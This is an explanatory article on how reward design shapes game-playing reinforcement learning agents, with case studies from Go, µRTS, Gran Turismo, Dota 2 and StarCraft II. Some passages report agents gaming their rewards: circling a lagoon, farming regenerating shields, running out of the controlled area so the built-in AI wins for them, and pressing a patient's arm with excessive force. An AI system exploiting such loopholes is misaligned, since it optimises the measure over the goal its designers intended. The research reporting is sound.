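This matters even in Go, which has no dice or hidden cards, because no program can calculate a full game to the end. It has to choose between moves whose results it can only estimate, and that uncertainty has the same effect as chance. With perfect play, the move that leads to the best final score would also win whenever a win was possible.

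In 2022, researchers tested a score-based reward with software modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. They trained one program on a 9×9 board to predict the final score difference and compared it with a program trained the same way on wins and losses. The score-based program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early, about 1,500 Elo points below the other program. By the Elo formula, it would win fewer than one game in 5,000 against that program. A strong amateur who studied its games noticed that it could not sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning, as the argument about uncertainty predicts.

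The experiment used one training run on a small board, and attitudes to risk may not explain the whole gap. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2020) had given a different reason to expect poor results from a score-based reward. They thought training would be unstable because a single point can change the winner.

### Slack moves by programs that only want to win

Rewarding only wins has the opposite effect. Once a program trained this way is almost certain to win, a move that keeps all its points earns little more expected reward than one that gives three away. Morandin and colleagues note that AlphaGo is known to play suboptimal endgame moves, which they attribute to its win-or-lose reward.

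Whether a move or strategy is suboptimal depends on the objective. A move that gives away three points but leaves the win secure is an error for a player who wants the largest margin, but not for one who only wants to win. A student who uses the program to learn good endgame play would also want to know about those three points. The CoastRunners agent likewise played very well if the aim was a high score, but very badly if the aim was to win the race.

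Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019) report in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that slack moves also occasionally lose enough of an advantage to change the result. They tested AlphaZero-style agents on a game with two chess kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far side, and the game is a draw after 180 moves. For part of their training, agents rewarded only for the result kept making moves that preserved a won position without finishing the game. Against a perfect opponent, they reached the move limit and drew. They eventually unlearned most of this behavior, but even at the end of training they did not resist as long as possible in lost positions.

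Agents that received a higher reward for faster wins learned perfect play quickly. They still received the reward only at the end of the game, and it fell steadily from 1 for an immediate win to 0 at the move limit. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a designer has to choose such a trade-off by hand. They also scored all the agents with this reward formula, which favoured the agents that had trained on it.

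Their alternative needs only a ranking of outcomes. An agent's reward is the share of recent training games that ended worse for its side, so an outcome better than 80% of them earns 0.8. This removes the hand-written formula, but there is still an exchange rate between outcomes, which now depends on how often each one occurs. If half the recent games were losses, the slowest win earns about 0.5 and the fastest about 1, while the longest-lasting loss earns almost 0.5. An agent might then risk a certain but slow win for a chance at a fast one. Schmidt and colleagues' fix adds a gap between the rewards for wins and losses, but the designer has to choose its size.

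KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, combines both goals with a limit on how much the score can count. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), it mainly does this to be more useful for analysing human games and for games with a handicap. KataGo's search maximises the sum of two terms:

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the program estimates at the start of its search, b is the width of the board, and c is a weight that Wu set to 0.5 and later lowered to 0.4. The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rises with the margin but levels off, staying between −c and c.

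On a full 19×19 board with c = 0.4, finishing 19 points better than expected adds 0.2, as much as a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of winning. Another 19 points add only about 0.08. If KataGo's expected result is a 5-point win and it chooses between the 70% and 95% plans above, the safe plan has a value of about 0.89 and the risky one about 0.51, so it plays safe. It would still accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a likely gain in points.

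The method in *SAI* keeps winning as the objective and changes what counts as a win. For each position the network estimates α, the number of points by which the player is likely to lead, and β, its confidence in that estimate. It then calculates the probability of winning if the player received x bonus points:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Suppose that α is 10 and β is 0.5. Without bonus points, the probability of winning is 99.3%, and a move that wastes 2 points lowers it only to 98.2%. If the program instead evaluates the position with a 10-point penalty (x = −10), the probability of winning is 50%, and the same move lowers it to 27%. This larger drop strongly favours moves that keep the points. The designer can set how close to even the penalty makes the game. According to Morandin and colleagues, human reviewers confirmed that SAI played fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, an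 open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero.

### Habits that outlast the reward

Intermediate rewards also affect which strategies an agent tries. An agent repeats whatever earned a reward early on and tries other things less and less often. µRTS has six types of action, so an agent that picks among them at random has a one in 1,296 chance of making four particular choices in a row. If early rewards then draw the agent towards a different routine, so that it makes each of those four choices only 5% of the time, the chance of the full sequence falls to one in 160,000. The agent may then never discover a plan that begins with those choices, even if that plan would earn a higher final reward.

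Huang and Ontañón observed such a habit in a version of µRTS where the goal was to produce as many combat units as possible. The shaped reward gave 7 points for each unit and 1 for each resource gathered or brought back to base. Agents trained on it gathered every resource on the map before they started building an army. The researchers think the agents did this because resources were the easiest reward to find, so they looked for other rewards only after the resources ran out.

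The agents with a helper show that gathering everything first was partly habit. The main agent was rewarded only for combat units, never for gathering resources, but it too gathered everything first when the helper guided it for a long time. Main agents guided for a shorter period dropped the habit and learned to gather and build at the same time, as professional players of such games do. In one comparison, one of these agents had three combat units by time step 890, while an agent trained on the shaped reward took until 1,410.

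The difference hardly shows in the final totals. In the version that skipped updates without rewards, agents with the shaped reward averaged 9.57 and those with short guidance averaged 9.48. The habit of gathering first would matter against an enemy that attacks early, because the agent would have nothing to defend itself with. But less guidance is not always better. In games against the random opponent, agents with short guidance averaged about −0.05, no better than agents with no intermediate rewards. Huang and Ontañón suggest that longer guidance helps an agent find the real reward consistently but "inflicts more bias" on how it does the task.

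Potential-based shaping doesn't rule out bad habits, because a badly chosen potential can steer the agent away from good moves for a long time.

### Expert bias and loopholes

A hand-chosen reward can fail because the designer is wrong about the game or because the reward doesn't express what the designer believes. In the first case, the agent learns the designer's mistaken idea of good play (*expert bias*). In the second, it exploits a *loophole*, a way to earn the reward that the designer never intended.

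The StarCraft agents that waited for enemy shields to recover exploited a loophole in their reward. Their designers were right that damaging the enemy helps to win battles, but the reward counted the same shield points each time they were restored and destroyed again. The CoastRunners agent also exploited a loophole by circling in a lagoon, which OpenAI had not intended to reward.

Poker illustrates how expert bias could arise. With $100 in the pot, human professionals used to bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous. In 2017 the poker program Libratus defeated top players while sometimes betting around $10,000 into such a pot. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, its co-creator Noam Brown explains that experts had long ignored these huge bets because they associated them with bad players. Professionals have since adopted them. If a designer in 2016 had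 penalised an agent for betting more than the pot, the agent would have played as the designer wished but would have been unlikely to discover one of the strongest ideas in the game.

A designer can often spot a loophole by watching the agent play, because the behaviour looks absurd. Expert bias is harder to notice, because the play looks sensible to anyone who shares the expert's belief. To find it, the designer has to compare the agent's results with those of agents trained without the reward.

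Many rewards fall in between. Combat units do help win games of µRTS, as the reward's designers believed, but the reward of 4 per unit may be too high. An agent can gain more reward from producing a unit than it loses by lowering its chances of winning. Rewarding the margin in Go is closer to expert bias. It relies on the belief that a larger lead is better, which is true in most positions but not when the extra points make the win less safe.

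Removing intermediate rewards removes the expert bias they carry, but agents can still exploit loopholes when they are rewarded only for the outcome. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without reward shaping. The agents' rewards were rising, so the researchers thought training was going as planned. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over and fought well enough to earn the reward for them. The fault was in the environment, not in the reward for winning, and the researchers fixed it by changing how the simulator handled the boundary.

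## The expert work that hand-made rewards take

To train a racing agent with intermediate rewards, a designer has to:

1. choose the events to reward or punish, such as moving forward, overtaking, leaving the track and hitting another car;
2. write code that detects these events while the game runs;
3. give each event a weight, which sets how many points it is worth;
4. train an agent;
5. watch it race, looking for odd behaviour as well as poor results;
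6. change the events, the code or the weights, and train again.

The detection code can be harder to write than it sounds. GT Sophy, an agent from Sony AI, outraced top human players of the video game *Gran Turismo*. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined its reward over time, and *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists eight parts. One part penalises Sophy for collisions it caused, so the designers needed a rule for deciding who is at fault in a crash. Another rewards overtaking, but only when the other car is within a certain distance, and two more discourage jerky steering.

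Most designers find their weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 of them had refined their latest one this way. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving at a disappointing level, and seven because the agent was exploiting a loophole. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars described their process, and all eight publications used rewards tuned by trial and error. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers jokingly call the process "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a neural network.

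### Why the work grows

The right weight for one event depends on the weights of the others. The same penalty for leaving the track may be too small if the agent earns a lot for speed, and so large that the agent barely drives if it earns little for speed. With nine possible values for each weight, a reward with four parts has 6,561 versions, and one with eight parts has about 43 million. Testing each version requires a training run, and a full run for GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

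An experiment at the games company Electronic Arts shows how abruptly results can change when reward weights are adjusted. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) asked a human expert to tune four weights for an agent that had to complete laps quickly without leaving the track. With a weight of 1 for speed and a penalty of 1 for leaving the track, the agent completed no laps. Adding a reward for following the track raised its success rate to 13.6%. Increasing the penalty to 10 raised the rate to 66%, and a penalty of 50 raised it to 93.6%. When the expert doubled the penalty to 100, the rate fell to 26%.

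That last figure is an average over five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The published average and spread are only possible if the agent completed all 50 test laps with one seed, 15 with another and none with the other three. A designer who tried only one seed could have judged the new penalty perfect or useless. Reliable tuning therefore requires testing every setting with several seeds, which multiplies the work.

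Afonso and colleagues also point out that new levels, assets or physics can make old weights unsuitable, so the designer has to tune them again. Their experiment did not include such a change. A reward that has to work in several environments at once also often takes many rounds of tuning. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) therefore tested a method in which people write a separate reward for each environment and a program infers a common one.

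Even if the game stays the same, a reward tuned for one learning algorithm can work poorly with another. Booth and colleagues studied this in a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has to eat as often as possible in 200 steps, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

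The researchers trained agents on 5,196 versions of this reward and ranked the versions by how often the agents ate. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one version, agents ate about 94,000 times during training at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 times at 0.99. Some of this is expected, because the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, as in the earlier example with the checkpoint. But changing only the algorithm had a similar effect. Across four algorithms and 107 rewards, the highest correlation between any two rankings was 0.25.

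This makes borrowing a reward risky, although 15 of the 24 practitioners in the survey had started from someone else's. It can also distort ablations. If researchers tune the reward for a complete program and then remove one component, the program may get worse because the reward no longer suits it, even if the component contributed little.

### What experts get wrong in an hour

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train an agent for the food and water game. All of them had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and tried about four rewards on average. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for the task in at least some layouts of the game. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

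This usually happened because participants scored how good each situation seemed, without adding up what the agent would earn over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, an agent earns the most by staying at the water and drinking, which gives it 0.3 on most steps. If it goes to eat and stays until it is thirsty, it loses 1 on every step of the walk back.

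Nearly all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward for eating. Many also fitted the reward too closely to their own set-up. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, agents ate about 138,000 times during training with the discarded reward, compared with about 1,000 times with the submitted one. The submitted rewards may still have suited the participants' own algorithms, which the test did not include.

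### Reward shaping compared with other ways to give an agent knowledge

*Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) measured how well people use reward shaping compared with two other methods. In *state abstraction*, the designer groups situations together so the agent treats them as the same. In the researchers' own method, based on *similarity*, the designer specifies how alike two situations and actions are, and the agent applies part of what it learns about one to the other. For example, an agent that tries a move on the left side of a football pitch could also learn about the mirror-image move on the right.

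The study's 51 participants were 48 computer science students with little experience of reinforcement learning and three experienced programmers. In the first experiment, which used a simple football game, the researchers supplied the potential-based reward, so participants were tested only on the other two methods, similarity and abstraction. Twelve of 16 students using similarity produced agents that performed better during training than an agent without added knowledge, but only three did with abstraction.

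The other 32 students used all three methods, with 45 minutes for each and a week between sessions. Half worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase prey on a 20-by-20 grid, and half on *Super Mario Bros*. The researchers also combined each student's shaping and similarity code into one agent. In the table, fewer steps are better.

| Method | Pursuit: steps to catch the prey, average during training | Pursuit: steps after training | Pursuit: agents that beat the baseline during training | Mario: agents that never beat the baseline |
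|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added knowledge (baseline) | 144 | 36 | – | – |
| Abstraction | 132 | 55 | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Similarity | 110 | 33 | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Reward shaping | 45 | 25 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Shaping and similarity | 37 | 29 | 14 of 16 | not reported |

Reward shaping was the best single method in Pursuit because the students needed only one simple idea. Fourteen of the 16 students rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey. The equivalent in Mario, a reward for moving right towards the princess, works poorly because Mario runs into enemies and falls into gaps. Testing an idea also took up to half a minute in Mario, but only a few seconds in Pursuit. Rosenfeld and colleagues think the time limit was the main reason for the poor Mario results.

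The three experts each worked on one game, with no time limit. They estimated that building a shaping agent took about 30 minutes for football, three hours for Pursuit and two hours for Mario. All three shaping agents learned faster than agents that used abstraction, but extra work on the reward improved it little. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen shaping functions, and the first was the best. The Mario expert reported that his shaping functions got worse the more time he spent on them, and that his best was the first or second he tried. But he found that adding more similarities kept helping.

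The Mario remark is based on one person's experience with one game, and all agents in the study stored their values in tables instead of neural networks. The remark also doesn't contradict the students' wish for more time, because a designer may need hours to understand a complicated game but gain nothing from further adjusting a reward that already contains the main idea.

Participants found reward shaping the most natural of the three methods overall, but people may prefer not to write rewards at all. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) reports a preliminary user study in which people did about equally well specifying a goal or a reward, but overwhelmingly preferred goals.

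### Evolving the weights

One way to reduce the work is to let a program find the weights. DeepMind did this for Capture the Flag in the first-person shooter *Quake III Arena*, where two teams compete to capture each other's flag the most times in five minutes. The game awards points for events such as capturing a flag. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training 30 agents together, each with its own rule for turning these points into rewards.

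During training, each agent learned to maximise its own reward, while a separate process compared the agents by how often they won. This process replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones and made small random changes to the copies' rewards and learning settings. An agent that earned many points without winning was therefore likely to be replaced, along with its reward.

The evolved agents won more often than strong human players. After 12 hours of practice against a fixed pair of them, two professional game testers won only 25% of games. DeepMind's best agents with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving below the level of strong humans, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. But the evolved agents also had a different network and trained in a population, so we can't attribute their lead over the agents with hand-tuned rewards to the evolved rewards alone.

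This method removes the need to set weights, but someone must still choose which events to reward. Here the game's makers had already chosen them by deciding what earns points. In a game without points, the designer would still have to choose the events.

### Rewards written by language models

By 2010, researchers were using evolutionary search to write entire reward programs, but the search required many training runs. In 2023, a system called Eureka instead used a large language model, whose knowledge of programming and the task can help it make better guesses. The model takes a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes several rewards as computer programs. Eureka trains an agent with each, keeps the reward that produced the best agent, and shows the model how each part of the reward changed during training. The model then writes improved versions, and the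 cycle repeats.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of this process for a robot arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and Eureka trained an agent for a million steps with each. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. A person still has to give Eureka a numerical measure of success, which may be as hard to write as the reward itself.

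Ma and colleagues did without such a measure in *Gran Turismo*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for rewards that would make an agent "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents with five of them. A second model used video and driving data to compare the agents, and one of the researchers wrote comments on the winner for use in the next round.

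In three of ten attempts, the final agent had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy. All ten kept their collisions and time off the track within limits the researchers took from Sophy's results. When a language model wrote the feedback instead of a person, only three of ten stayed within the limits and one beat Sophy. So the system replaced most of the design work, but a person still had to watch the agents and describe what was wrong. The researchers also gave the game's data clear names and comments before passing it to the model.

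Afonso and colleagues gave a language model the narrower job of setting the four reward weights in their racing game. OpenAI's o3 raised the success rate from 12.4% to 73.6% after one round of feedback and to 80.4% after five. The human expert peaked higher, at 93.6%, but needed three rounds of feedback to get above 73.6%. The model and the expert both saw only written statistics, and people had already chosen the four things to reward. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o and o3.

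The *Gran Turismo* rewards suggest that language models inherit human ideas about good play. All 200 that Ma and colleagues examined included parts for making progress, avoiding collisions and staying on the track, and 91% discouraged jerky driving. Sophy's reward also covers all of these. The model's rewards also had a doubtful feature: 55% encouraged staying near the centre line, although racing drivers use the full width of the track to take corners faster. Human comments and training results can correct such a mistake, but only if the system also tries rewards without it.

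Loopholes also remain a problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports tests on simulated robots in which systems of this kind selected rewards by a benchmark score or a model's judgment. Of 67 trained humanoid agents, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reward for walking or crawling, but two of the researchers rated the movements of all nine as unnatural. The paper attributes this partly to the benchmark, since a simple program that hopped backwards scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

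### Labour against computation

A designer can avoid all this work by rewarding only the outcome, but the agent then usually needs more simulated games. Which option is cheaper depends on the price of a training run. Let c be the cost of training one agent with the hand-made reward, w the cost of the designer's time, and n the number of test runs before the final one. The hand-made reward then costs w + (n + 1)c in total. If an outcome-only agent needs k times as much training to play equally well, it costs kc. The hand-made reward is cheaper when

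k > n + 1 + w/c

Suppose the designer's time costs $5,000 and developing the reward takes ten test runs. If a run costs $10, the hand-made reward pays off only if it makes training more than 511 times as efficient. If a run costs $10,000, the threshold falls to 11.5, and the test runs account for 10 of that. Hand-made rewards can therefore use a lot of computation, especially when the designer has to test each version several times.

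Training an agent takes little computing time in Pursuit. The expert spent about three hours on the shaping agent, while the computer needed only 8.5 seconds to train an agent for 10,000 games. In three hours, it could have played about 12.7 million games. Training takes much longer in *Gran Turismo*. The researchers stopped each run in the language-model search after a fifth of the usual training, so each agent took about two days if computing time grows in proportion to the length of training. On the same assumption, twenty such agents and one full final run add up to about 50 days on a graphics processor and a dozen consoles, five times as long as training Sophy once. This computing replaced most of the expert's work, though the total time spent on Sophy's own reward, including all the test runs behind it, is unknown.

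In some games, no practical amount of training makes up for missing intermediate rewards. DeepMind's agents learned nothing in Capture the Flag when they were rewarded only for the match outcome. In Go, where self-play produces a winner from the first game, AlphaGo Zero became very strong from results alone, but it needed millions of games.

When the game changes, an agent trained with either kind of reward may need retraining. A hand-made reward may also need new weights, test runs and expert time, while a reward for winning stays the same. However, a studio that trains many agents for the same game can reuse one good hand-made reward for all of them, as long as it keeps the learning algorithm for which the designer tuned the reward.

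## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Pokémon Red: games where intermediate rewards were used

Two of the strongest game-playing programs of the 2010s learned partly from intermediate rewards. OpenAI Five beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, and later that year DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II. Both games are much longer than chess or Go and hide part of the map from each player, which makes it harder to learn from the final result alone.

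In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, a *hero*, and strengthens it with gold and experience, which come partly from killing small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2021) describes how the program OpenAI Five learned the game. In a match of about 45 minutes, the program acts about 20,000 times, each time choosing from between 8,000 and 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. It sees only the parts of the map near its own team's units and buildings.

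In StarCraft II, where players gather resources, build bases and command armies, useful strategies are also hard to find by chance. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will play worse at first if it tries building aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, argue that random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. Self-play doesn't solve this problem. Although almost every game has a winner, neither copy of the agent can learn that aircraft are worth building if neither ever uses them properly.

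### The rewards in OpenAI Five

OpenAI wanted its Dota 2 program to have the best possible chance of beating professional players, but trained it on a list of rewards rather than on winning alone. Team members wrote the list at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game. According to Berner and colleagues, this first list worked fairly well and needed only minor changes later. The table gives most of the rewards.

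| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Damaging the enemy's ancient | Up to 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier that delivers items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
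| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 either way | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Striking the blow that kills a creep | −0.16 | The hero |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second | The hero |

The penalty for killing an enemy hero offsets part of the reward for the gold and experience that the kill brings. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, for example, these earn rewards of 1.8 and 0.4, and the penalty reduces the total from 2.2 to 1.6. The penalty for killing a creep has the same purpose and leaves a total of about 0.4.

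The health reward goes down when a hero gets hurt and up when it heals. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has a score of

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2

and the reward is twice the change in this score. Falling from full health to 75% costs about 0.25, but falling from 25% to zero costs about 0.93, so the agent has more reason to protect a weak hero. Leaving discounting aside, a hero gains nothing overall by getting hurt and healing again.

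Gold works differently, because the agent keeps the reward even if it later loses the gold. Under potential-based shaping, it would lose the reward too. Berner and colleagues say that they modelled their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantees "do not apply here". The policy that earns the most reward may therefore not be the one that wins most often.

### Adjusting the rewards during a match

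OpenAI subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If a hero earns 3 points by collecting 500 gold, each enemy loses 0.6. OpenAI (2018) explains that this keeps the agents from finding situations that benefit both sides. Otherwise, two copies of the program could avoid each other, collect gold and both score well. With the subtraction, equal gains cancel out. The losing team also receives −5 when the winners receive 5.

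Heroes become much more powerful during a match, so they can collect far more reward near the end than at the start. To keep the agent from neglecting the early game, OpenAI multiplies every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the match began. After 30 minutes, this factor is 0.216, and destroying a barracks is worth 1.3 points instead of 6. Winning is still worth 5.

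How strongly a win influences the agent's learning also depends on the discount factor. OpenAI expresses the discount factor as a *horizon*, the delay after which a reward counts for about 37% of its full value, and lengthened it from 60 to 840 seconds during training. Suppose a game has lasted 30 minutes and the agent could win in another five. With a horizon of 60 seconds, that win is worth as much to a hero as 26 units of gold collected immediately. With a horizon of 840 seconds, it is worth about 2,700. (Both figures ignore the sharing of rewards between teammates.) The agent therefore learned almost entirely from the intermediate rewards at the start of training, and winning became important later.

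*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) also notes that the long horizon favours winning and destroying towers over short-term gains such as gold and kills. Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with horizons longer than its original 180 seconds. Its win rate rose, although each further increase in the horizon helped less.

### Team spirit

A separate copy of the same network controls each of the five heroes. If each hero received only the rewards from its own actions, it would have little reason to leave gold for a teammate who could use it better. But if the heroes shared all rewards equally, each would often receive rewards for its teammates' actions, which would make it harder to learn which of its own actions were useful.

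OpenAI controls this trade-off with a number called *team spirit*, written τ (tau). A hero with an individual reward of ρ (rho) receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where ρ̄ is the average of the five heroes' individual rewards. Suppose one hero earns 5 points and its teammates earn nothing, so the average is 1. With a team spirit of 0, the hero keeps all 5 points. At 0.3, it receives 3.8 and each teammate receives 0.3. At 1, all five receive 1 point.

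The final goal is the team's success, which calls for a team spirit of 1. But in short training runs, Berner and colleagues found that agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at the start, and those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. They think heroes first need clear feedback on their individual skills. OpenAI Five's main training run therefore started at 0.3 and ended at 1.

Team spirit is also a hand-crafted part of the reward, but it contains little guidance on how to play Dota 2. It determines who gets credit for an event, and a designer could use it in any team game.

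### Strong results with an imperfect reward

OpenAI Five won both of its games against OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that the human players abandoned. Without those, it won 99.0%. It played a restricted version of the game, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items, and it used hand-written rules to choose which items to buy.

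A good reward alone was not enough to beat the best Dota 2 players. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that an earlier version of the program lost to two professional-level teams, eight months before the match against OG. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to eight times as much training computation. By the end of the ten-month main training run, the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

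Berner and colleagues say that the rewards probably influenced the program's playing style. Early in training, it focused on large group fights rather than gathering resources, and often couldn't recover if the enemy avoided those fights. Later it played more like human teams and gathered resources when it was behind. But the researchers did not train a comparable agent with different rewards, so they could not tell how much of this came from the rewards.

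A team member looking for a fault found clearer evidence that the rewards did not fully match winning. Replacing 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Training had not found this improvement. Berner and colleagues believe this is because the total reward stayed about the same, so training on it would not have favored the change.

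The designers also added at least one reward that may have been unnecessary. At one stage, the five heroes tended to stay together on one of the three *lanes*, the paths that connect the bases. Staying together earned more in the short term but gave up the resources on the other two lanes. OpenAI therefore assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and subtracted 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong one. At the start of a match, 34 seconds in the wrong lane took away more than the 5 points awarded for a win. OpenAI later trained agents with and without the lane assignments and found that the assignments made little difference.

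OpenAI had a similar experience with *creep blocking*, in which a hero slows its own creeps by standing in their way. An earlier program for one-on-one games had learned the trick from a special reward. A team member later left a two-on-two agent training over a holiday, and it learned creep blocking without that reward.

OpenAI discovered a bug in the reward used by the version that first beat amateur teams in 2018. Heroes received a large penalty for reaching level 25, although higher levels make a hero stronger. The bug may have done limited damage because heroes reach that level only late in a match, if at all. An agent can therefore play well despite a serious error in its reward, but a similar error in the reward for gold, which heroes collect throughout the match, could have done much more harm.

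### Dota 2 agents trained only on wins and losses

OpenAI tested outcome-only rewards in both versions of Dota 2. In one-on-one games, the agent learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while midway through training. It reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo, which OpenAI describes as semi-professional level. OpenAI's best one-on-one program reached 90.

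Berner and colleagues ran a small five-on-five experiment that used a different TrueSkill scale. On this scale, a team that acts at random has a rating of 0, and a team rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games. The agent trained on wins and losses reached 155, compared with about 100 for a program with hand-written rules that can defeat beginners and 254 for the version that beat OG. The researchers were surprised that the agent learned to beat the hand-written program consistently. The agent played less effectively early in a match, but it had learned to coordinate fights later on.

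The researchers also changed the horizon from 180 seconds to one hour, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the intermediate rewards. The longer horizon was reasonable because, with a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 20 minutes away counts for only about 0.1% of its value, and an agent without other rewards would have almost nothing to learn from at the start of a match.

Berner and colleagues call the intermediate rewards important for successful training, and the experiment shows a large gain in efficiency. If OpenAI Five had learned ten times more slowly, its ten months of training could have taken more than eight years. But the agents without these rewards still learned, and nobody trained the five-on-five agent long enough to find out how good it could become.

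### AlphaStar and human build orders

AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. DeepMind relied on human games to help the program explore. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, all by people in the top 22%. It then improved by playing against other agents, with a penalty whenever its choices drifted from those of the network trained to imitate humans.

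It could also earn what Vinyals and colleagues call *pseudo-rewards* for following a strategy from a human game. Before a training game, the system picks a recorded game at random and extracts two descriptions of how the human played:

- the *build order*, which lists the first 20 buildings and units in sequence;
- a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game.

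The build-order distance is the number of insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the agent's list into the human's. If the human built a power source, a barracks, a refinery and a second barracks, and the agent built the same list without the refinery, the distance is 1. The distance for the overall record is the number of entries that differ. The agent receives more reward when these distances are smaller.

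Each pseudo-reward is active only 25% of the time, and the network estimates its value separately from the chance of winning. The target also changes from game to game. An agent whose target includes early aircraft has a reason to build them even if it still uses them badly, so it gets a chance to learn how. A fixed reward for aircraft would push the agent towards them in every game.

The designers still needed knowledge of StarCraft to decide that build orders and lists of units were good summaries of a strategy, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. The targets also came from human players, so the pseudo-rewards encouraged the agent to explore strategies that people already used. But in its official test games against people, AlphaStar chose its own strategy without any target.

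The final program reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. The imitating network had already ranked above 84% of them before any reinforcement learning.

To measure the value of human data, Vinyals and colleagues trained simpler versions on one map with one race. The table shows each version's Elo rating, on a scale where a program that never acts has 0 points.

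| Training method or program | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Very easy opponent built into the game | 418 |
| Elite opponent built into the game | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for drifting from the imitating network | 1,400 |
| The same, plus strategies from human games as targets | 1,540 |

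The paper's rating formula uses e (about 2.718) where the usual Elo formula uses 10, so a given rating gap means a less one-sided contest than in chess. By the paper's formula, the 140 points the targets added correspond to winning about 59% of games.

Human data made the agent much stronger. Without any, it was weaker than the very easy built-in opponent. That agent had the same limited amount of training as the others, so its low rating doesn't prove that more training would have failed too. Most of the gain from human data came from imitating people and staying close to what they did. The last 140 points can't be credited to the pseudo-rewards alone, because the agent could also see its target strategy, which may have helped it organise what it learned.

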